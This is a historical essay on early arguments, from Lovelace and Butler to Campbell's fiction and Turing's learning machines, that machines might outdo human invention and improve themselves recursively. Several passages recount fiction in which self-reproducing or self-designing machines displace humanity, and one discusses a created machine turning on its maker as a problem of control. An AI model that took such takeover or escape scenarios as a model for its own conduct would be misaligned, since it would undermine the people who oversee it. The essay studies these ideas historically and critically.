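# Early claims that machines would surpass human inventiveness, and the precursors of recursive self-improvement

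## The claims and the terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make improvements, so that each gain helps produce the next. The phrase is now common in the AI industry, and Willison (2026), a programmer who uses it as a tag on his weblog, describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors". The idea is much older than the phrase. Before 1960, a few writers, mathematicians and engineers argued that machines could eventually invent and do mathematics better than people. Some added that machines able to copy, build or redesign machines would make this progress self-reinforcing.

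Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who had a working program-controlled computer by 1941, put the claim most plainly. His 1957 lecture *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle* ("Thoughts on automation and on the problem of the technical germ cell") described a workshop that could copy itself and grow into a whole industrial plant. At the end, Zuse suggested that such workshops might also make computers, and that machines that evolved this way might one day carry out "inventions and mathematical developments … better than man". The translation appears in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines.

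### Four claims

A listener in Berlin could have accepted part of Zuse's suggestion and rejected the rest, because it runs together several claims that do not stand or fall as one:

1. A machine can produce something its maker did not foresee.
2. It can do so better than people.
3. Designing machines is among the things it can do better.
4. The gains therefore compound.

A program that designs electric motors by combining parts at random might produce a motor that none of the engineers who wrote it had thought of, but that runs badly. The design would be unforeseen, though any of the engineers could have done better. With a better search method, the program might produce motors that beat the best human designs. But motors can't design anything, so these motors wouldn't produce further improvements.

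Now suppose the program is used to design computers and finds a faster one than any human team could. When engineers move the program onto the new computer, it searches the same limited range of designs and finds the same best one sooner. A machine has outdone people at designing machines, but no further improvement follows. For the gains to compound, the new computer would have to enable the program to find designs it couldn't find before.

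Programmers know a real case of this kind. An optimizing compiler is a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions and arranges them to run fast. Run on its own source code, it can produce a faster copy of itself. Run the faster copy on the same source code and out comes the same result again. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond, and sets against it an investor who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. That investor's holdings *y* grow at a rate proportional to their own size:

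dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y, so y = 100,000 × e^(0.04t), with t in years.

After fifty years the holdings come to about $739,000. An investor who spent all the interest would still have the original $100,000.

Even reinvestment, where each gain helps to produce the next, does not guarantee an explosion. If the first redesign adds ten points to a machine's performance and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains run 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on. Their total never passes 20, so performance levels off. How far compounding goes depends on how quickly the returns to redesign shrink.

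### Copying, improving and the four loops

Self-reproduction means that a machine builds a working copy of itself, and the copy need not be an improvement. *From Idea to Reality* recounts a demonstration of this by the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who in 1957 described two kinds of wooden block, A and B, that could hook together as either A-B or B-A. When he shook loose blocks in a channel, they collided but never linked. If he added one linked A-B pair, the collisions tilted loose blocks into position and more A-B pairs formed. A B-A pair likewise produced only B-A pairs. Because each new pair was a faithful copy, the pairs did not improve. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted a self-reproducing machine that could also pass on mutations to its descendants.

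Self-improvement is a change a system makes to itself that makes it better at some task, whether it works faster, makes fewer errors or solves problems it couldn't solve before. A system can improve itself without copying itself, as a chess program does when it plays better after practice. The improvement becomes recursive when practice also makes the program better at learning from practice. The "self" can be a single machine or a line of machines, so Willison's gloss about successors fits the term.

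Before 1960, people who thought that progress in machines could drive further progress had quite different mechanisms in mind. Four labels help compare these mechanisms, although nobody used the labels at the time.

- In the design loop, a better machine designs a still better machine, which does the same in turn. This is the mechanism behind the "intelligence explosion" that the British statistician I. J. Good named in 1965, in a passage that Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quotes in full. It cannot start until somebody has built a machine that is already a very good designer.
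- In the learning loop, a machine changes its own rules or program in the light of experience, including the rules by which it learns. One machine is enough.
- In the selection loop, machines are copied with variations and the better variants survive. No designer has to understand why a variant is better, but something has to sort the good from the bad, and most variants will go to waste.
- In the production loop, machines build more machines, including computers, so that the stock of machinery grows by its own work.

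The production loop can run without any of the others. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would draw materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight and assemble copies of themselves for people to harvest. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he thought the scheme made economic sense only if the machines doubled in number faster than money does at compound interest. He wanted the number of machines to grow exponentially without any change in what they could do, and he advised against letting a machine evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

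In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, the book that contains the chapter, Taylor and Dorin sort early work on self-reproducing machines into two main kinds, one on evolution as a route to superintelligent AI and the other on general manufacturing. This is close to the distinction between selection and production. Their subject mostly excludes the other two loops, learning and designing a successor, because a machine can do either without being able to reproduce.

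*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, credits von Neumann with coming very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1949, when he spoke of automata that produce more complex automata than themselves. Von Neumann and Good both describe a series of machines in which each outdoes the last. But von Neumann's automata could gain complexity without any intelligence, through mutations in the descriptions they copied. In Good's argument, the first step requires an intelligent designer, so evidence that one of these processes works is weak evidence for the other.

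### Lovelace's objection

All of these ideas went against a view of machines that a reader in 1957 would have taken for common sense. The classic statement of that view was by then more than a century old and concerned the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and produced mathematical tables by long chains of additions. The Analytical Engine, which he never finished, was to have a store for numbers, a "mill" to do arithmetic on them, and a program of instructions on punched cards, an idea he took from the Jacquard loom. It would also have been able to choose its next action based on earlier results.

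Babbage lectured on the Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840. Two years later Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published an account in French, which Ada Lovelace translated into English in 1843 as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. In her *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned that people tend to overrate a new invention at first and then undervalue it when it disappoints them. To prevent the first mistake, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform", a remark that later authors repeatedly had to answer.

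Lovelace thought the engine could still surprise people, though readers often take her statement to mean that a computer never can. She pointed out that the engine had to be told the order of operations, but nobody had to have worked out the answer beforehand. Someone could even make up a series at random, run it on the engine and get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected little practical use from this and called it a kind of philosophical amusement. In the terms of the motor example, she accepted that a machine could produce something unforeseen but doubted that it would be any good.

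Lovelace accepted that the engine would outdo people at calculation. She gave the example of the Moon's motion, where astronomers had published competing values for about 295 coefficients. The values had different signs for 14 coefficients and matched exactly for only 101. Some of the discrepancies might have come from the observations, but Lovelace blamed most such errors on mistakes in the calculations, which she said the engine would "entirely obviate". She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could first express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could operate on.

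Lovelace denied that the engine could find a method or anticipate a mathematical truth that people had not yet reached. Its powers would extend only as far as human knowledge of analysis, the branch of mathematics it was to serve. At most it might help discovery indirectly, because mathematicians who had to recast their formulas for a machine would come to understand them differently. An answer to Lovelace therefore has to show a machine arriving at a method that its makers did not give it, because an unexpected number alone is not enough.

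Lovelace was also writing about a particular machine, Babbage's engine. She thought that everyone would agree on whether it could follow the whole of analysis only after it had been built and used, but it was never completed. The electronic computers that arrived a century later differed from Babbage's design in that they could rewrite their own instructions, and the English mathematician Alan Turing based his reply to her objection on that difference.

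### Programs held in memory

The Analytical Engine's instructions were on cards and its numbers were on columns of discs. Lovelace admired this separation and wanted mathematicians to separate operations from quantities just as clearly in their thinking. Some of the first electronic machines also separated instructions from numbers. Operators had to reset plugs and switches to give a new job to Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking machine, or to the American ENIAC.

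A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, and in the same form, as numbers. A program can therefore alter itself by doing arithmetic on its own instructions. The mathematician Max Newman explained the principle to the Royal Society in March 1948 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* reproduces. In it, the memory is a street of numbered houses, each containing a number. An order might consist of the four numbers 11, 13, 27, 4. The 4 means "add", so the machine adds the contents of houses 11 and 13 and puts the sum in house 27. Because the order is also stored in a house, another order can fetch it, add one to its first number and put it back. The next time the machine carries out the order, it will add the contents of house 12 instead of house 11.

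The early uses of programs that changed their own instructions were routine. In a 1947 lecture, Turing described how a computer could find the reciprocal of a number *a* without dividing, by starting from a guess *u* and repeatedly replacing it with u + u(1 − au). If *a* is 3 and the first guess is 0.3, the next two are 0.33 and 0.3333, and the remaining error, measured by 1 − au, shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. The machine uses the same few instructions on every round, so it needs a way to stop. One way was to have it calculate a quantity equal to 1 when the error had fallen below 2^−31 and to 0 otherwise, and add this to the instruction at the point where the program forks. The loop repeats until the quantity is 1, when the addition produces a different instruction that takes the machine out of the loop.

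Haigh, Priestley and Rope found in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014) that engineers of the period put programs in memory mostly for practical reasons, because a shared memory made setup quicker and the hardware simpler. They did not do it so that machines could reinvent themselves. Von Neumann's 1945 draft design for a computer called EDVAC, which historians usually treat as the source of the idea, restricted self-alteration. A program could change the memory location an instruction referred to, but could not turn an "add" into a different operation. Later designs, including von Neumann's own, dropped the restriction.

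Historians disagree about where the idea of the stored program came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the abstract machine that Turing described in 1936, which holds its program in memory as symbols and can therefore change it. Haigh and colleagues reply that the people building computers in the 1940s seldom referred to Turing's theoretical work. A working stored-program machine existed from 21 June 1948, when a small prototype at Manchester University ran its first program, which was seventeen instructions long.

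Turing acknowledged that this was a modest start on a reply to Lovelace. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and letting it alter its own instructions provided a mechanism, but this by itself "does not get us very far". A program that overwrites its own instructions at random will usually break. The hard part is telling good changes from bad ones, and keeping instructions and data in the same memory doesn't help with that.

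## Machines that make better machines in satire and fiction, 1863–1935

In July 1860, nearly ninety years before a computer could alter its own program, the American botanist Asa Gray described a process that sorts good changes to a machine from bad ones. His example, in a review of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for The Atlantic, was boats. People fit a new rig or rudder to an old boat, keep the versions that suit each purpose and let the rest wear out. Over time the first simple boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the chapter on the nineteenth century in Taylor and Dorin's history, suggests that nobody had published such a comparison between living things and technology before. Boats do not reproduce, so Gray could say only that the variations would spread as they do among cattle "if boats could engender". Three years later an English sheep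 farmer in New Zealand tried to make the comparison without that condition.

### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler sailed to New Zealand in 1859 and read Darwin soon after he arrived. In June 1863 he sent a letter signed "Cellarius" to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, which printed it as *Darwin Among the Machines*. He rewrote and enlarged the letter twice, and it became three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator finds a country whose people destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier, after reading a treatise against them. His translation of the treatise, "The Book of the Machines", contains the fullest version of Butler's argument.

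Butler traced the descent of all machinery from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the giant steamship of the day. Machines vary because people keep altering them, and people also select among them. Among machines, Butler wrote, "subservience to the use of man" plays the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He described watches as descendants of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and imagined that they might one day drive clocks to extinction.

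He then turned to speed. The treatise's Erewhonian author supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, points to how far machines have come in the last thousand, and asks what they could not become if the world lasts another twenty million. He fears no machine then in use, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different".

Butler argues that people are not really free to choose which machines to keep, because they compete with one another and anyone who neglects machinery or makes do with inferior machines falls behind. He is answering an objection that the treatise itself states: if people do the selecting, machines can only become better servants, because a machine that stops serving its owner will die out. Each person can have a good reason to take the better machine, while everyone together becomes too dependent on machines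 to stop using them. The treatise estimates that if people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks.

In Butler's account, machines could come to rule without rebelling. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to be treated well, since the machines would still need them. His letter of 1863 called for the destruction of every machine. He added that if this was impossible, it proved that human servitude had already begun.

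The treatise also considers the objection that machines cope badly with surprises. It concedes that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma", but replies that an oyster is ready only for the emergencies it usually meets, and that machines are constantly gaining ways to handle theirs. Steam engines already oiled themselves and regulated their power with a governor, and railway carriages had buffers, and people kept these improvements because they worked.

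Butler argued that gains compound as people use machines to make better machines, but he did not argue that machines could invent or design anything themselves. He noted that calculating engines did sums faster and more accurately than people, but people still thought of every improvement. The treatise comes closest to describing recursive self-improvement where its author remarks on the labour that people spend on "making machines breed always better and better", and sees no limit to the results.

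The only support for "no limit" is the speed of past progress, which human inventors achieved with the help of machines. That speed might justify expecting similar progress for as long as the inventors remain, but it is not evidence of what machines would do without them. In 1863 Butler himself thought that the machines would be in serious trouble if humanity disappeared.

### Reproduction by many different machines

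Machines can accumulate improvements as animals do only if they pass them on, and critics could object that machines do not breed. In his 1863 letter, Butler was undecided about whether machines could reproduce. He wrote in one passage that the birth of machines would always remain in human hands, but a page later he allowed that they might develop reproductive organs, because people wanted them to, and joked about "a fertile union between two steam engines".

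By 1872 he had a better answer, arguing that people could be part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the humble-bee (bumblebee) is part of red clover's. Red clover cannot reproduce unless the bee fertilises it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

Butler suggested that certain classes of machine might breed for all the rest, just as a few ants breed for a colony in which most never do. This was his answer to the possible objection that machines do not produce their own kind, since machinery makes thimbles but no thimble ever made a thimble. He pointed out that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis.

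He thought a complicated machine such as a steam engine was more like "a city or society" than a single thing. Each of its parts is made by machines specialized for that part, and another department of the same system assembles them. A steam engine does not have to build another steam engine, provided that the machines as a group can produce every machine in the group.

This answers the objection, because self-reproduction does not by definition require a single machine to do the whole job. It also replaces a puzzle about definitions with the practical question of whether a country's machines, taken together, can make every part and carry out every step of assembly. In 1872 there were a great many parts and steps that no machine could handle, and people did that work. The treatise concedes that machines had only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

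The comparison with the bee fails for a different reason. Engineers both build machines and design the changes to them, whereas a bee carries pollen but does not design the clover. If the engineers disappeared, machines would have no source of new designs, while clover that lost its bees would need another carrier for its pollen.

### How seriously Butler meant it

Some reviewers in 1872 took the chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition that June, and professed "the most profound admiration" for the theory. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and suggested that their target was another book, which he would not name. Neither explanation gives much support to reading the chapters as a forecast.

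The novel's comedy also suggests this. Its narrator describes the Erewhonians as "easily led by the nose" and too ready to give up common sense for logic. The treatise calls for destroying three hundred years of inventions. After arguing for several years over whether to save a kind of mangle used by washerwomen, the Erewhonians settle on 271 years, which is just long enough to condemn the mangle. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

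In *Erewhon*, a second Erewhonian writer replies to the treatise by arguing that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, and that man is a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, the facts in the treatise are evidence that people are evolving by means of machines, and there is no rival species to fear. Butler had already argued this in his own voice in *Lucubratio Ebria*, a second letter to The Press, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* dates to 1865. He wrote in 1901 that this view had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*.

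Commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. Most likely, he enjoyed seeing how far he could take a bad analogy and was never quite sure how bad it was. He worked on it for nine years, which suggests he didn't mean it only as a joke. But *Erewhon*, which Turing later cited, is a satire, and Butler himself called its reasoning specious.

### Marshall and Eliot

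Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described machines that could evolve without engineers. In about 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club at Cambridge. He wanted to know how much of the mind's activity mechanical causes could explain, and imagined a machine with sensors, moving parts and many internal wheels. Whenever two wheels turned at the same time, the machine would join them with a loose band. Each time they did so again, the band would tighten, until turning one wheel also turned the other. The machine would thus learn to associate things that had occurred together. Marshall also let it learn from the good or bad results of its actions, and added a second tier of wheels, the "Cerebrum", which would let it think through a series of future events.

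Marshall then supposed that the machine "might make others like itself", with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and run longest. Accidental variation and competition for fuel make this a full selection loop, with no need for anyone to breed or judge the machines. Marshall combined this loop with a machine that learns. But the rule for tightening the bands stays the same however much the machine learns, so a better way of learning could come only through its descendants.

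Marshall's paper was a thought experiment, and it assumed the hardest part, that a machine made of wheels and bands could build another. The paper had little chance to persuade or provoke anyone outside the club because it did not appear in print until 1994.

In George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator predicts machines that will supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled people out of work first and eventually the most intellectual people too. Butler's treatise had spent pages on whether a potato or a steam engine might have some kind of consciousness, as if the future of machines depended on it. Eliot's machines have no consciousness, yet they make changes as intricate as those of human language while remaining "blind and deaf as the inmost rock". If such intricate work doesn't require consciousness,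 as Eliot suggests, then showing that a machine has no inner life doesn't show that it can't outdo people at invention.

### From breeding to design

Machines superior to people were familiar in fiction by the 1920s. HILOBROW's *Radium-Age Robots* recounts how the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy had sent Gulliver to a land of musical machines that regard organic life as "a loathsome disease of matter". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, but they do not know the formula for the living material they are made from. Their owners keep it in a safe, and when the robots revolt and besiege the last humans, that document is all the humans have to bargain with.

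Butler's version also survived into the 1930s. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the early twentieth century, quotes a 1933 story by Laurence Manning in which alien robots laugh at the idea that people are masters of their machines: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

In "Automata", published by the British writer S. Fowler Wright in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929, machines take over people's work. They stop needing people to service them, begin to reproduce, and eventually design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. The only escape Wright offers, similar to the one in *Erewhon*, is a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery and the conditions that could produce it again.

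Wright reached his conclusion by extending the accelerating technology of his own time into the far future, so he had much the same evidence as Butler for a far larger claim. Selection can work without any understanding, but a machine that designs its offspring has to work out what would make a better machine before one exists. A machine that could do this would avoid building endless failures, and progress might take far fewer generations. But a long record of improvement in machines does not show that they are getting any closer to this ability. People had devised all the improvements made to locomotives in the century before 1929.

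In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, also published in 1929, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal predicted that people would use artificial life to assist them but would let it evolve freely only in experiments. He thought the next step in evolution would be "mechanical man", a human being with more and more artificial parts, which is closer to Butler's machinate mammal than to Wright's automata.

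### The machines of "The Last Evolution"

The American writer John W. Campbell, who became editor of the magazine Astounding in 1937, worked through the design loop one machine at a time in *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932). The story is set in 2538, when machines think for themselves and do all the work. Only two million people remain, and most of them play games. A few still do science with the machines. The machines can follow any idea to its correct conclusion, while people have an "illogical, brilliant imagination" that lets them glimpse a result without knowing how to get there.

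Then invaders arrive from another star, with a beam that kills every living thing and leaves machines unharmed. They draw their power from the annihilation of matter, a source that people have known about for six hundred years and never managed to use. The defenders need that energy and a screen against the beam. Their efforts lead to a series of new machines:

- **F-1.** Nearly all the science-machines drop their separate work and build one new machine together, in a day. They give it a new type of memory and fill it with everything they know, from every branch of science. The emergency drives this step, and pooled knowledge makes it possible.
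- **F-2.** F-1 wakes and asks a human scientist, Roal, for his thoughts. Roal is wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton, and guesses that at close range the two might bend space until they are in a new one. F-1 answers that no logic could have climbed to this step, though it is perfect when worked backwards. It builds F-2, which runs on the annihilation of matter and has unlimited memory, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing and takes it apart.
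- **C-R-U-1.** F-2 makes a ruler to coordinate the other machines. It is not a better scientist. Under its direction they build an automatic plant, which within hours turns out thousands of small warships. This step adds organisation and production, with no advance in the ability to design.
- **The hostile sphere.** The warships lose, and F-2 finds the screen too late to save anyone except Roal and his colleague Trest. Roal muses that the last machine of evolution will consist of "pure, living force". F-2 takes this as a hint, puts up a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a globe of force a foot across. F-2 cannot read its mind. The globe announces that beings of matter are inefficient, and attacks. F-2 destroys it with a beam from the power plant.
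- **The golden sphere.** F-2 tries again, with C-R-U-1 beside it, and this time the sphere is benevolent. It doubles in size, turns the invaders' flagship inside out without damaging it, and sends them home.

Machines design a more capable successor three times in this series: the science-machines build F-1, F-1 builds F-2, and F-2 makes the spheres. Roal supplies the idea for F-2 and for the spheres. According to the story, F-1 has all of science in its memory but still needs a man to tell it where to begin. In those two steps, Campbell's machines are close to Lovelace's view of the Analytical Engine, which could follow analysis but could not anticipate a truth. But Campbell was not consistent. The science-machines design F-1, an entirely new type of brain, with no hint from Roal, and F-2 later finds the screen without help. Even before F-1 exists, a science-machine fits itself with new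 tools that nobody ordered.

The loop also stops with the spheres, and Campbell gives no reason why. They eventually number "countless millions", but he describes none of them building anything better than itself.

F-2 makes a hostile sphere whose thoughts it cannot follow, and survives because it still controls the power plant. Neither Butler nor Marshall had to face this problem of control. Campbell does not explain what F-2 did differently the second time, so the story offers no solution to the problem beyond better luck.

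Campbell published "The Machine" in Astounding in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. In the plot summary given by *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and give it the task of making better versions of itself. The resulting machine provides for all their needs, and they lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves. When they begin to treat it as a god, it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it. Campbell reduced the loop of machines designing better machines to a single instruction, and his story is about what happens to people if the machine succeeds.

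Fiction cannot establish whether it would work. F-2 is better than F-1 because Campbell wrote that it was. He could as easily have written that F-1 burned out its generators building a machine no better than itself, and nothing known about machines in 1932 would have made that version less believable. The fiction did break a vague idea into steps that a reader could picture, and it showed where they might fail, such as when an idea is missing or a successor turns on its maker. But it gave less reason to expect such machines than Butler's satire did, because Butler could point to watches, governors and machines that made parts for other machines, while Campbell in 1935 could not point to any machine that had designed something.

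## Alan Turing on learning machines, 1947–1951

Unlike Campbell, Alan Turing had a real computer design to work from. He joined Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1945 to design a stored-program computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and described it to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Nobody had built the ACE yet, and no computer had invented anything, but Turing could describe the kind of program an inventive machine might run, and by 1950 he had tried out a crude one.

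### From routine work to learning

Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, the people who did long calculations by hand. He divided those who would work with it into servants, who fed it cards and repaired it, and masters, who planned its programs. He thought mechanical limbs and sense organs would eventually replace the servants. He saw the masters' jobs as at risk too, because once a technique became routine, someone could program the machine to do it. Turing said the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

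A machine like this takes over only methods that people have already worked out. Turing also imagined a program that could change itself when there was good reason to. After a while, its instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" but still produce worthwhile calculations, perhaps reaching the original goal much more efficiently. He compared the machine to a pupil who learns a lot from his master and then adds much more by his own work. Since nobody would have foreseen the machine's progress when writing the first program, he thought people would have to regard it as intelligent.

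Turing said that no person adds very much to human knowledge, so it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. He thought a machine, like any mathematician, would need training and contact with people.

His 1948 report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, suggested a way to separate good changes in such a machine from bad ones. The machine would have two extra inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. Pleasure signals would tend to preserve its current habits, while pain signals would disrupt them and let them vary at random again. A human teacher would send the signals, so a person would still judge what counted as an improvement.

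### The machine of the "heretical theory"

Turing gave his fullest description of a learning machine in about 1951, in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme called The '51 Society. The machine would communicate by typewriter and spend most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge. Its schoolmaster would know no details of its inner workings, to prevent cheating. Someone who knew the mechanism could choose lessons that simply built up a structure he had planned in advance, which Turing thought would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

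The machine would work as follows:

1. It keeps a list, in order of time, of everything people type to it, everything it types back, and every move and card it plays.
2. It makes "indexes of experiences" so that it can find things in the list. One index might give the times at which each word came up. Another might hold patterns of pieces on parts of a Go board.
3. When it has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation, finds what it did in similar situations and how that turned out, and chooses accordingly. If the precedents disagree, a crude rule will do at first, such as going with the majority.
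4. The schoolmaster has two keys, for pleasure and pain, that tell the machine whether an outcome was good. Over time it also learns to seek or avoid other things that have regularly accompanied pleasure or pain, such as the schoolmaster's anger.
5. A tape of random 0s and 1s feeds into its choices, so two machines that have the same lessons need not turn out the same.
6. Late in its education, it also records important parts of its own configuration and so begins to "remember what its thoughts had been". It can then invent new kinds of index and study its own rules for choosing.

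The last step makes this a learning loop. Suppose a pattern has come up in nine games of Go, and attacking turned out well in the first five and badly in the last four. By majority vote, the machine attacks. Later it might discover that its early games, against weak opponents, are a poor guide, and start counting recent games double. The vote would then be eight to five against attacking. The machine could also use the better rule when it studies its other rules. Alfred Marshall's machine of wheels and bands could not revise its own rule for learning in this way.

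Copeland notes that Turing returned to this point several times in a 1952 radio discussion, arguing that an effective learning machine must also learn to improve its methods of learning. But he didn't estimate how much the methods would improve. He expected the crude rules to work reasonably well from the start, since engineers sometimes solve problems by considering only whether one quantity rises or falls with another. That is a reason to think the machine could begin learning, but it is little evidence about whether later gains would be large. If crude rules are already good enough, better ones may add less.

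In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper for the philosophy journal Mind, Turing considered how a machine could change its own rules if those rules determine everything it does. He answered that some rules stay fixed and learning changes only less ambitious ones, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States.

Teaching with only the pleasure and pain keys would be slow, because a teacher with no other channel can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments he gives. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language.

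### Ten choices and 1,024 machines

The experimenter could also steer the machine's education by overruling the random tape and picking 0 or 1 himself at, say, ten points. Ten such choices can go 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so an unaided machine has one chance in 1,024 of drawing the same ten digits. Turing concluded that about one machine in 1,024 "or more" would develop as far as the one that had help. The proportion could be higher because a different set of choices could work just as well.

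A laboratory that did not know the ten right choices in Turing's example could give the same lessons to 1,024 machines and have about a 63% chance that at least one would make all ten by luck. With twenty choices, it would need more than a million machines for the same chance, because each further choice doubles the number needed. Turing acknowledged that the example was inexact, since "degree of development" is subjective and the machine that had help might also have been lucky in its other choices.

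In the 1950 paper, he defended randomness with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or guess at random. The only answer is 81, so counting finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing that allows repeats takes 149 tries on average. Guessing does better when there are many solutions and long stretches without any. Turing thought learning was like this, because a great many forms of behaviour might satisfy the teacher.

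### Child machines and critical minds

The 1950 paper is best known for the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought a machine would need to store at most about a billion binary digits to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need about fifty years to fill that storage, if they discarded none of their work.

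As a quicker method, Turing proposed that programmers write a much simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and then educate it. They were unlikely to get the child program right at the first attempt, so they would teach one, try another and see which learned better. Turing likened this to evolution, with changes to the child machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it. The procedure was meant to produce better and better learners, but a person would choose the changes and judge the results.

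In the same paper, Turing wrote that a machine could help to make up its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure. It could also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He made the remark in passing, in reply to the objection that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought, and gave no example.

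Turing also asked whether a machine's ideas could multiply. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below a critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, an idea can lead to others, and those to more, until they form a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him clearly subcritical.

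The arithmetic shows why the threshold matters. If each idea leads on average to *r* new ones and *r* is below 1, a single idea from outside produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r) ideas, counting itself.

The expected total is 2 ideas if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. It has no limit if *r* is 1 or more. A small increase in *r* near 1 can therefore greatly increase the total.

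Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" but did not answer, and he described the analogy as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument. The analogy concerns how many ideas a mind produces, not whether the mind gets better at producing them. By his account, some people already have supercritical minds, and they do not undergo an intelligence explosion.

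### Replies to Lovelace

Turing did not think that Lovelace, his best-known critic, had been wrong about the machines she knew. She had died almost a century earlier, and the evidence available to her gave no reason to believe that the Analytical Engine could think for itself. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

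Lovelace's objection was still current in 1951. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, describes a series in which the physicist Douglas Hartree spoke first and Turing third. Hartree told listeners that a machine could only do "what we know how to order it to perform". Ten days later, on 15 May, Turing agreed in "Can Digital Computers Think?" that this was a fair description of how people used computers at the time and probably would for many years, but he denied that it was the only way to use them. He had already noted in his 1950 paper that the word "only" was not in Lovelace's sentence.

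Turing said that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but that they need not know what the order will lead to. Someone who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding germination. He argued that philosophers and mathematicians often assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, and so see no merit in merely working out the consequences. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behaviour from a hurried calculation. He had also written a short program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

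These examples show that machines surprise people, which Lovelace had already accepted. Turing's surprises came from his own haste, and the number program was unpredictable but discovered nothing. The pupil machine of the 1947 lecture would answer her, because it would end up with a method that its makers did not give it, but Turing had no such machine to show. In 1950 he reported that he had taught a simple child machine "a few things", but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful. In the 1952 discussion he said that the teacher had needed to intervene a great deal even for simple operations.

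### Gödel's theorem and the price of new methods

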